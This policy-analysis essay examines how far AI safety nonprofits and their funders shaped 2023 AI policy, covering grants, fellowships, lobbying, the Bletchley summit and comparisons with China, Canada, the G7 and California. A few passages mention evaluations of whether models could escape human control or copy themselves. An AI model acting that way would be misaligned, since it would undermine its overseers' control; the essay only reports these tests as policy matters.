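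The words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear in the Bletchley Declaration, though Sunak had used them freely the week before. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reported that his speech of 26 October raised the prospect of humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence. So the safety groups' strongest language reached the prime minister but was not in the negotiated text. The declaration also left out Hogarth's international research body, a licensing regime and any limit on training. Measured by preference attainment, the safety groups did well on framing and badly on almost everything else.

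### Sunak's reasons for a summit

Sunak had good reasons, unrelated to the nonprofits, to want a summit. His party was far behind in the polls, and an election was due by January 2025. According to the Times column *Rishi Sunak's three goals for AI summit*, only one of his three aims had much to do with AI. Before the event, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government noted criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus. Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, he wrote that the prime minister could point to some successes, though voters were unlikely to notice.

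By March, Britain already wanted to lead the world's discussion of AI. The white paper said the country was well placed to "lead the international conversation" on governing AI and promised an approach that Britain was free to choose after leaving the EU. The May statement made the same claim about safety. Dunn adds that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Britain had no leading foundation model of its own, so it could only bring together the people who had one.

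These motives explain why Sunak held a summit better than they explain why it was about catastrophic risk. He could have invited the same leaders to talk about growth, or about public services and investment, as France did when it hosted in 2025. Safety had the advantage that no other government had claimed it, since the EU was already writing the rules and the United States had most of the companies. Britain also had unusually many people working on safety, at DeepMind and at the institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and London. The nonprofits had helped to build that community, so even if Sunak was looking for a flattering role for Britain, he was choosing from options they had helped to create.

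Sunak's interest in AI's dangers did not make him keener on regulation. On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as "keenly light touch". In October, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The New Statesman linked this to his hope of attracting the big AI companies' European headquarters. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) reported that in late 2025 he was still saying the right thing was "not to regulate", and that he praised the companies for volunteering to have their models tested. A government that wanted to look serious about AI without burdening anyone could use the safety groups' account of the risks while ignoring much of what they proposed.

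China's presence also shaped the result. According to Politico, Britain expected China to attend despite objections from allies, and Gill noted that Elon Musk called its involvement "essential". Two weeks before the summit, Beijing had launched its own AI governance initiative, in which it asked for a larger voice for developing countries, and the declaration has several lines in that spirit. A text that both Washington and Beijing could sign was unlikely to include binding limits on either country's companies, whatever the nonprofits had asked for. Both governments could more easily accept a warning about models that might escape everyone's control, because it did not blame anyone.

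On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies on a plan for testing new models before release. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found the plan light on detail. But it gave a role to the AI Safety Institute, the summit's most lasting result, which Sunak created from Hogarth's taskforce. The institute's later tests included whether a model could escape its creators' control, which the Alignment Research Center had already tested with GPT-4.

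## Grants, staff placements, lobbying spending and claims of impact

Jess Whittlestone was seconded to the British technology department, and in Washington an outside group paid the salaries of staff in Senate offices. Grants, placements and lobbying leave dated public records. The amounts are weak evidence of influence, since the better-funded side often loses in Washington, but the dates can rule out some causes.

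### Open Philanthropy's grants

In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million. This total covers years of grants for many kinds of work. The table lists the main grants to people close to American policymakers, including people at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology specialists and places them in government offices and think tanks.

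| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2021 | CSET | $97 million | Launching and running the centre |
| January 2022 | First class of technology policy fellows | $2.9 million | Training and placements |
| February 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1.4 million | Fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and prizes |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
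| May 2023 | RAND | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, graduate school, China studies and research |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | General support |

The Horizon figure comes from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings. Most of the other figures come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Politico put the biosecurity gift to RAND at $10 million, while Open Philanthropy lists $14 million, perhaps because it added to the gift later.

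The dates make it less likely that Open Philanthropy simply paid RAND to shape the executive order. In March 2023, a month before the first of that year's gifts, Matheny had already asked a Senate committee to consider tracking the powerful computers used for AI. The October gift came in the same month as the order, too late to have paid for the research behind it. That leaves the $5.5 million from April and the biosecurity money as possible funding for that research. The biosecurity money may have supported RAND's work on screening synthetic DNA.

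Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's earlier work as a reason for the April gift, which also suggests that the views came before the money. RAND has denied that funders influence its analysis. Even if that is true, the money could have mattered by paying for more analysis of a kind the funder already liked.

The older grants to CSET are more likely to have influenced policy. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of the centre's money, and both Matheny and Ben Buchanan worked there before they joined the White House. Without CSET, the Biden administration would probably have had fewer candidates with years of experience working on AI, chips and China. But the two men might have done similar work at another university or think tank.

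The Center for AI Safety received the grant three months before its extinction statement, but the money paid for philosophers and research competitions, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. Politico reported a separate $5.2 million grant from late 2022, which is more likely to have paid for staff time on the statement.

### Horizon's fellows

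Horizon's fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, which paid for the first class before Horizon became a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy lists 15 fellows in that class, ten of them at think tanks and other nonprofits, such as Brookings and CSET. The other five worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Defense Department, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. None is listed at the White House, which negotiated the voluntary commitments, or at the Commerce Department, which had to carry out section 4.2 of the order.

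In October 2023, Politico counted more than a dozen Horizon fellows, including several who worked for senators. The three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow for AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. At least two attended the Senate's closed AI forum that September.

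Critics quoted by Politico raised concerns about conflicts of interest and policy priorities. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. The AI researcher Deborah Raji worried that a focus on existential danger would lead lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest companies.

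Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. The following month, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that fellows and host organisations choose each other after about ten weeks of part-time training. He also said Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

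Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that described the programme as open to people who shared the funder's concern with global catastrophic risks. It also promised ideological diversity and said candidates didn't need any particular worldview. Even without screening for beliefs, a programme can attract people who agree with its funder, especially when the advertisement mentions the funder's interests.

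Horizon was also less financially independent than Zwetsloot's answers might suggest. Good Ventures supplied about 99 percent of the grant money that Grantable lists for Horizon in 2023. The Maurice Amado Foundation, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy named as another supporter, gave $10,000. But Horizon spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so most of the Good Ventures money was probably for later years and couldn't have affected 2023's policies.

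Congressional offices played down the fellows' work. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides supervised his fellow. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said Young's fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act. Offices under scrutiny would probably say this. Even if the fellows were as influential as the critics feared, most of those Politico found in government were in Congress, which adopted none of the four policies. The licensing plan that worried Raji had not become law by the end of the year.

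Fellows at federal agencies are harder to rule out as contributors to the executive order. Bruce Reed said that cabinet departments had supplied much of the order, so a fellow at Homeland Security or the Defense Department could have drafted part of it. Politico didn't report a case of this.

### Ben Buchanan's secondment

Buchanan is a stronger case than any Horizon fellow, because he worked in the White House and became its top adviser on AI. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner described personnel documents showing that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring him over from CSET. The 1970 law lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

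Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. Horizon placed fellows under the same law but paid their salaries itself, so the objection to private money in government is stronger against Horizon's arrangement than against Buchanan's.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He pointed out that President Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts. Compliance with ethics rules answers the charge of corruption, but it doesn't rule out influence, which can be legal.

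The documents also can't show whether Buchanan's views came from his funder. As the Examiner acknowledged, donors often support people who already agree with them. If Open Philanthropy funded CSET because its scholars already thought AI mattered to national security, and one of them then made policy on that basis, his personnel file would look the same as if the funder had told him what to think. Showing the funder's influence would require other evidence, such as that his views changed after the grants, that the donor gave instructions, or that he would never have been considered for the job without CSET.

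The Examiner linked Buchanan's export controls to Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested, by noting that the company urged the new administration in 2025 to keep such controls. But Buchanan worked on the chip restrictions of October 2022, before Anthropic had released a chatbot. The company's support three years later is poor evidence that it or its investor was behind them.

### Lobbying spending

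The AI companies had far more money than the safety groups in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic had barely begun to lobby. The table compares their lobbying spending with that of the largest technology companies and AARP, whose head met Vice President Harris that July.

| Organisation | Federal lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
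| AARP | $3.9 million | July to September 2023 |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | 2023 |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | 2023 |
| Cohere | $70,000 | 2023 |

The figure for the five large companies comes from Lazzaro, AARP's from Axios (2023), and OpenAI's from Axios' *2023 tech lobbying in review* (2024). TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives a total of $610,000 for the three AI startups. The five large companies had spent more than 100 times as much the year before, though this covered all their lobbying, including on antitrust and privacy. AARP's total also covers much more than AI.

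The Center for AI Safety had only "recently" registered its first federal lobbyist when Matsakis wrote about it on 20 October. It had therefore done hardly any registered lobbying under its own name by the time Biden signed the order. Lobbying disclosures alone would suggest that Google and Microsoft had a great deal of influence and the safety groups almost none.

The same method would also miss OpenAI. According to Raw Story, the company reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, so all of its $260,000 came in the last quarter. By then Sam Altman had met Biden and Sunak and testified to the Senate, and OpenAI had made the voluntary commitments. Under American law, neither testimony to Congress nor a written answer to an official's request for specific information counts as lobbying. Companies and think tanks could therefore have considerable influence without filing anything.

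Much of the lobbying seems to have followed the government's interest in AI. Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023) counted nearly 140 organisations that mentioned AI in their first-quarter filings. A press article reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali put the total for the whole year at 451, of which 334 had never lobbied on AI before. In that article, Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies attributed much of the activity to the number of AI bills Congress was writing.

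The labs have since become ordinary Washington lobbyists. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), about seven times what it spent in all of 2023. OpenAI spent $1.2 million. In 2023 officials were seeking both companies out, so neither needed that kind of budget to get a meeting.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) studied the less visible routes to influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a paper on regulatory capture, in which policy serves an industry at the public's expense. Of the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed, 15 mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider), 13 advocacy, 10 the industry's influence on academics, and 9 its control of information. Seven thought the companies' prestige made officials defer to them.

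These numbers show which channels the experts mentioned, but they don't measure how much any channel changed policy. This is the usual weakness of the attributed-influence method, which measures reputation. Still, the experts' answers suggest why a lab with a tiny lobbying budget might matter. Its executives can set the agenda over dinner, and it knows things about its own models that no official can check. The study concerned companies, but safety nonprofits could use several of the same channels, particularly agenda-setting and research.

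### Groups that arrived too late

Some of the groups that journalists listed as part of the safety network hardly existed when governments were making their decisions. Matsakis described three new ones in October 2023:

- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which published polls and wanted political solutions to catastrophic risks, launched in August.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on risks from frontier AI, began publishing research in late September.
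- Americans for Responsible Innovation was still hiring. Its founder, Eric Gastfriend, was paying for it himself.

None of the three can have caused the July commitments, the White House's decision to issue an order, or Sunak's decision to hold a summit. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute said it had met two dozen lawmakers by October, and its polls were getting press coverage, so it might have slightly raised interest in the final weeks before the order. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's parent, Rethink Priorities, had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance, so its researchers could have advised officials before the institute launched.

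Organisations that were already working when ChatGPT came out, such as the Future of Life Institute, GovAI, CSET and the Alignment Research Center, are more likely to have influenced 2023's AI policy than newer ones. A count of safety groups in Washington at the end of 2023 would exaggerate how many could have influenced that year's policies. Some of the newer groups probably formed because of political interest in AI, though their critics blamed them for creating that interest.

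### Shared investors, directors and trustees

The nonprofits and the labs also shared money and people, which makes it harder to divide the credit between them. The connections went back to 2016, when Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The following year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and described the grant as support for safety work. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

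By October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended that year's April and October gifts to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four directors. In September, Matheny, who decided how RAND spent the gifts, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company had set up to choose some of its directors. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee". He joined six months after his March testimony, so the trust seat can't explain it. But while RAND was advising on the order, its president had a formal role at a company the order would cover.

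Critics thought these ties gave Open Philanthropy a reason to favour rules that protected OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Mike Levine, its spokesperson, said rules on frontier models would do the opposite, because only companies with vast resources would bear the costs. Neither argument applies very strongly to section 4.2. Reporting a test result costs little compared with training a frontier model, so the duty did not keep small companies out or put large ones at much of a disadvantage.

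In 2023 Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work. That made personal greed an unlikely motive, but he could still have wanted Anthropic to succeed because he thought it was safer than its competitors. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

People in the network also disagreed about licences for advanced AI, one of the most important proposals of 2023. Altman and Matheny supported them. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said he opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners". If shared money had produced a common policy, people in the network should have agreed on licensing.

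The overlap matters most for Anthropic. In June it proposed that companies register large training runs, and some of the credit for that might belong to the investor and the ideas behind the company. Anyone estimating what would have happened without Open Philanthropy from 2015 onwards would have to consider whether Anthropic would have existed in the same form. The overlap matters much less for Google, Microsoft or Meta, because Politico described no comparable financial ties. The two groups can still be separated for most of the companies that signed the July commitments.

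### What the organisations claimed

Nonprofits tell donors, staff and journalists different things about their influence. The table lists several of these claims and their intended audiences. The last column gives a judgement about whether the speaker had reason to overstate or understate that influence.

| Speaker | Claim | Audience | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | France "backs major FLI position" on general-purpose AI | Newsletter readers | Overstates |
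| RAND's president, 2023 | RAND's analyses "informed" a coming executive action | His own staff | Overstates |
| Horizon's director, 2023 | Horizon avoids taking policy positions | Readers interested in charities, soon after Politico's report | Understates |
| RAND's spokesperson, 2025 | The president had "no role" in crafting the order | A reporter, after Trump had revoked it | Understates |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | It "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security | The public, when it changed its name | Overstates |

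Coefficient Giving's claim is plausible as a statement about the field, given how much it had spent by 2023, but the claim doesn't identify a government decision that would otherwise have been different. The Center for AI Safety had a similarly broad original aim for its extinction statement, which was to make the risk a respectable subject. It can reasonably claim that the subject became more respectable, but that is a much weaker claim than having influenced a clause in the Bletchley Declaration.

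GovAI's work suggests a larger role than its own account of the British summit does. Its 2024 briefing with Demos traced the summit partly to the government's 2021 AI strategy. But a GovAI researcher led "Frontier AI Regulation", the paper that anticipated the US executive order's wording on models that evade human control. The strongest evidence of GovAI's influence comes from comparing texts, and might be missed by anyone relying on organisations' descriptions of themselves.

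Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, made one of the more careful assessments, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, based on interviews with fellows and people in Washington. The assessment credited the institute with placing more than 50 fellows in policy jobs and reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors as "one of the best bets" for developing policy talent.

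These results are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. People who apply to a policy fellowship already want policy careers, so some would have found jobs without Horizon. Fellows are also likely to speak well of a programme that paid them. Founders Pledge said it was too early to judge the effect on careers, and it didn't credit Horizon with the executive order or any other policy of 2023. Zwetsloot expected the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term". When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked him for highlights of the first year, he mentioned a fellow who had helped run the government's free Covid test and mask programme.

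Horizon tells critics that it only supplies talent and has no policy agenda, so claiming credit for an AI rule would prove them right. Many people who advise officials privately also have reason to be modest, because officials are more likely to consult those who keep quiet about their role.

Such work can leave little on the record. On 19 April 2023, for example, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations started by the founder of eBay. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, stressed that it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND later confirmed the email to Politico and said the document had not been final.

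Alstott wrote this five months before his own testimony and four weeks before Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. Nothing in a grant database or RAND's published work would have revealed it. The email shows that RAND staff were giving policymakers detailed proposals in the spring of 2023, before the White House had announced that it was working on an executive order. It isn't evidence that the plan succeeded, because Biden's order didn't create any licences. Other recipients may have kept similar documents private.

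## Comparisons with other countries and with later years

Nobody can observe what AI policy would have been in 2023 without the safety nonprofits. The nearest substitutes are comparisons with governments that had few such groups around them that year, and with later years, when the groups had grown but the people in power and the labs' positions had changed. Neither comparison isolates the nonprofits' effect, because several things always differed at once.

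### China's rules on chatbots

China regulated generative AI before the US government had secured even voluntary promises. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) came out in July and took effect on 15 August. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) attributes them to ChatGPT's performance and the public interest that followed. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April, 20 days after the date on the pause letter. It had finished rules on deepfakes five days before ChatGPT came out, but soon decided that those rules didn't deal well with text.

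Those rules and an earlier set on recommendation algorithms grew out of the Communist Party's worries about online content. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces them to 2017 and Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose what people read, a role the party considered its own. In 2020 a magazine article based on the work of labour sociologists described how delivery apps put their workers in danger, and within a year the draft rules on algorithms included protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. The sociologists had no part in the decision to regulate algorithms, but their work probably led to that clause, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

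China's 2023 measures are mostly about content. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect copyright and label generated images and video. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment. The measures contain no compute threshold, no tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and nothing about models escaping human control. They also exempt developers until they offer a model to the public, so a Chinese company could train an extremely dangerous model without any obligations under these rules, whereas the American order's duties began with training.

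The safety nonprofits' letters affected what Chinese scientists discussed in 2023 but had no visible effect on China's rules. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduces the summary of an October 2023 report by the Beijing group Concordia, which found that several Chinese experts had signed the pause letter or the extinction statement and that the risks of frontier models had become a common topic at Chinese conferences that year. Concordia also found that China wasn't using its regulatory tools to address those risks.

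### Canada's voluntary code

Canada is a better test of framing than China, because Canadian officials had certainly heard the safety groups' argument. The Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, briefed Justin Trudeau on advanced AI for parliamentary questions. Its *Question Period Note* (2023) starts with ChatGPT, then covers the extinction statement and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. (The government's catalogue dates the note 21 May, but the statement came out on 30 May, so officials must have updated it.) Few public documents show the statement and the letter getting so close to a head of government.

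Officials suggested a much more conventional answer for Trudeau. He was to mention discrimination against marginalised groups and "broader potential impacts on society", and to urge Parliament to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which his government had introduced five months before ChatGPT's release. The officials added that, in response to stakeholders' comments, the government was planning amendments to cover broader risks. The letters may have contributed to this plan, but so may many other comments.

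In August and September, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry, consulted 92 groups and individuals on a voluntary code for generative AI. ISED's *What We Heard* lists two safety groups, AI Governance and Safety Canada and the Campaign for AI Safety, alongside Anthropic, Microsoft, several banks and a joint submission from the National Ballet and the Canadian Opera Company. Some participants, whom ISED didn't name, wanted the code to apply only or mainly to "frontier systems". One reason they gave was consistency with the United States, which would matter as much to a company operating in both countries as to any nonprofit.

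Canada's voluntary code, which the minister launched on 27 September 2023, covers generative systems with general-purpose capabilities, whatever their size. ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) asks developers to attack their own models to find weaknesses and, for some systems, to arrange outside audits before release. It has no compute threshold, doesn't mention loss of control, and doesn't ask developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called the code a bridge to the coming law. In ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), officials attributed the code to the worry that followed ChatGPT.

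Canada had two of the most famous people worried about extinction from AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Bengio's institute, Mila, signed the code. The code still dealt with bias, transparency and misuse, so famous scientists and open letters were evidently not enough to get catastrophic risk into a policy. Safety groups might reply that they were barely organised in Canada at the time. One of them, AIGS Canada, published its white paper on AI policy on 18 October, three weeks after the code's launch.

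### Japan and the G7

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited in April, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida was the first world leader he met on his travels in that role, according to Asia News Network's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*. That month Kishida said the G7 would discuss ChatGPT and that "international rules need to be created" (Inquirer's *Japan PM Kishida Says G7 Summit Will Discuss ChatGPT*, 2023). The leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May. The only reason given in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Hiroshima AI Process* is that generative AI was developing and spreading fast. These accounts mention no safety nonprofit. They do mention OpenAI, but a courtesy call by its chief executive isn't much evidence of influence.

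The G7's subject changed between May and October. The leaders' instructions in May, quoted in *G7 Leaders Create "Hiroshima AI Process" to Discuss Generative AI Regulation* (2023), listed governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as possible topics. The result was a voluntary code, which the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates to 30 October, the day Biden signed his order. G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers to test for:

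- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers from the use of tools and the control of physical systems
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, disinformation and threats to democratic values
- events that could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity

US officials probably brought the clause on self-copying to the G7, having just negotiated similar language with American companies. The first four items on the G7's list, and the bias part of the fifth, follow the White House's voluntary commitments of July almost exactly, in the same order. The Alignment Research Center, through its self-copying test, may therefore have influenced a text negotiated under Japan's chairmanship without approaching the Japanese government. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* instead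 interpreted the clause as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

The table sets the three texts beside the American order.

| Text, 2023 | Official explanation | Safety nonprofits known to have taken part | Compute threshold | Loss of control | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures, July | Healthy development and national security; observers name ChatGPT | None | No | No | No |
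| Canada's code, September | Concern after ChatGPT | Two of 92 participants | No | No | General adversarial testing only |
| G7 code, October | Spread of generative AI | None | No | Only as self-copying | Yes |
| US executive order, October | Earlier federal work and the president's concern | Some, directly or through labs and think tanks | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reporting results |

### What the three cases imply

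Three governments with little or no contact with AI safety nonprofits began work on new rules or codes within a year of ChatGPT's release, and China and Canada had started work on AI rules earlier. If those countries are a fair guide to what Washington and London would have done without the nonprofits, both would probably have made some policy on generative AI anyway, and the nonprofits' share of the credit for its occurring at all is close to zero. The three countries are a poor guide to whether Britain would still have held an international summit on the safety of frontier models, because none of them chose to hold one.

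The framing of AI policy differed between countries. Compute thresholds and explicit language about AI evading human control appeared in US policy but not in China's or Canada's texts. Nonprofits were active in the United States, so this is the pattern we would expect if they had influence. But the United States and Britain also had most of the leading labs, and the United States had national security staff who had spent 2022 restricting chip exports. Safety groups set up offices where the labs and interested officials were, so the comparison can't separate the groups' influence from that of the labs and officials. It does weaken the idea that public letters alone changed what governments wrote, since the letters were available everywhere.

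Comparisons between countries also face what anthropologists call Galton's problem. In 1889 Francis Galton objected to a study of customs across many societies because some might have copied their customs from others, so they couldn't be counted as separate cases. Governments copied one another in 2023 too. A country that borrowed American language also absorbed some of any influence the nonprofits had on American policy, which made it look more like the United States. The comparison therefore probably understates the nonprofits' effect on framing, if they had one, and the G7 code is the clearest example.

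### California's SB 1047

In 2024, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and made them liable for serious failures. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Some of the labs had changed sides. The AI Now Institute notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months later. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it wasn't certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they were worried about California's innovation economy. The institute has long disliked the focus on extinction and argues that it brought governments and companies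 closer together, so its account of the companies' motives calls for some caution, but the letters and Newsom's veto are on the public record.

California's SB 1047 is a useful comparison because political conditions were similar. Democrats controlled California in 2024, as they had the White House in 2023, and public concern about AI had barely changed. The safety groups were better organised than before, but they lost once the companies stopped agreeing, which suggests that they had needed the companies' consent in 2023. The comparison is not conclusive, because a binding law is harder to pass than a promise or a reporting duty, and a governor whose state hosts the companies has more to lose than a president does.

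The successor to California's SB 1047 supports this a little. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Anthropic endorsed this one. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked eight months earlier.

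### After the change of president

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, in January 2025, seems to be the clearest case of party control deciding policy. Public worry about AI was steady, and the safety groups had more staff than when Biden signed the order. The revocation fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found about how much an administration's own position matters.

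Other things changed besides the party in power. The AI Now Institute dates the shift in tone to October 2024, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that presented the government chiefly as a supporter of American AI companies in their competition with China. By then the labs had also become less favorable to regulation. The nonprofits had grown but had lost political standing, and in April 2025 Senator Cruz opened an investigation into one of the groups that had campaigned for SB 1047. A group with twice its former budget may well have less influence than before if an opponent chairs the relevant committee, so the number of staff or grants is a bad measure of the nonprofits' strength in these years.

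The international summits also moved away from safety. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025 and called it an AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. President Macron used it to advertise French nuclear power for data centres, and Vice President Vance told the audience he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The work that continued from the 2023 Bletchley summit was mostly technical. The scientific report that summit had commissioned, with Bengio as chair, came out just before the Paris summit and still covered loss of control.

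That same week Britain's Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Those priorities are closer to what the safety nonprofits wanted than to what the AI ethics groups wanted, though the new name could be read as a retreat from the safety groups' agenda. The institute kept testing frontier models, and in 2026 it assessed GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. The Trump administration also renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several companies still give it their models voluntarily.

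Something similar happened in China, starting from a lower base. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state research centres that made its debut on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its members had been warning about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. Singer and colleagues think that Bletchley and the extinction statement made this risk a respectable policy subject in Beijing by including prominent Chinese figures. If they are right, the one-sentence statement from a San Francisco nonprofit had some effect on Chinese institutions two years later. The effect is clearly limited, since the association mainly represents China abroad, doesn't test models itself and has brought no binding rules for frontier developers. Singer and colleagues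 suspect that the government backs the association chiefly to get a seat in international discussions.

In Canada, by contrast, the outcome was mostly an accident of party politics that had very little to do with AI. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when the government prorogued Parliament before the 2025 election, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, had urged MPs not to give up on it. He was still appearing before a Commons committee in January 2026 (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2026), and his access had improved even though the bill had failed.

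The EU's rules on general-purpose models have lasted best. They began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later even though, according to the AI Now Institute, European politics had moved to the right and the Commission had withdrawn a planned law on AI liability. The most likely reason they have lasted is their legal form. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing part of an EU regulation takes a new proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the member states. The rules' survival is therefore weak evidence about who wanted them in 2023.

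### May and September 2026

Two episodes in 2026 come nearer to an experiment, because they fell four months apart under the same president.

In May, Trump was about to sign an order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. The order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose cyber abilities had alarmed officials and which Anthropic had chosen not to release widely. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the plan. On 21 May, with executives already travelling to the ceremony, Trump postponed it indefinitely. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had all called the president to object. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would in practice become a licensing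 requirement.

Trump's stated reason was that the order might slow America's lead over China. He had held that view for some time, so the calls may have reminded him of it more than changed his mind. Still, the timing suggests that the calls swayed him, because the order had seemed settled days earlier and Sacks himself had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it.

The safety groups had considerable support. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter asking for testing and approval before release. The Future of Life Institute published a poll the next day in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models first and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The institute is an advocacy group, but even if its poll greatly overstated support, a majority still agreed with it. That majority had no effect that week. Musk,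 who had signed the institute's pause letter in 2023, used his direct access to the president three years later to oppose the safety groups.

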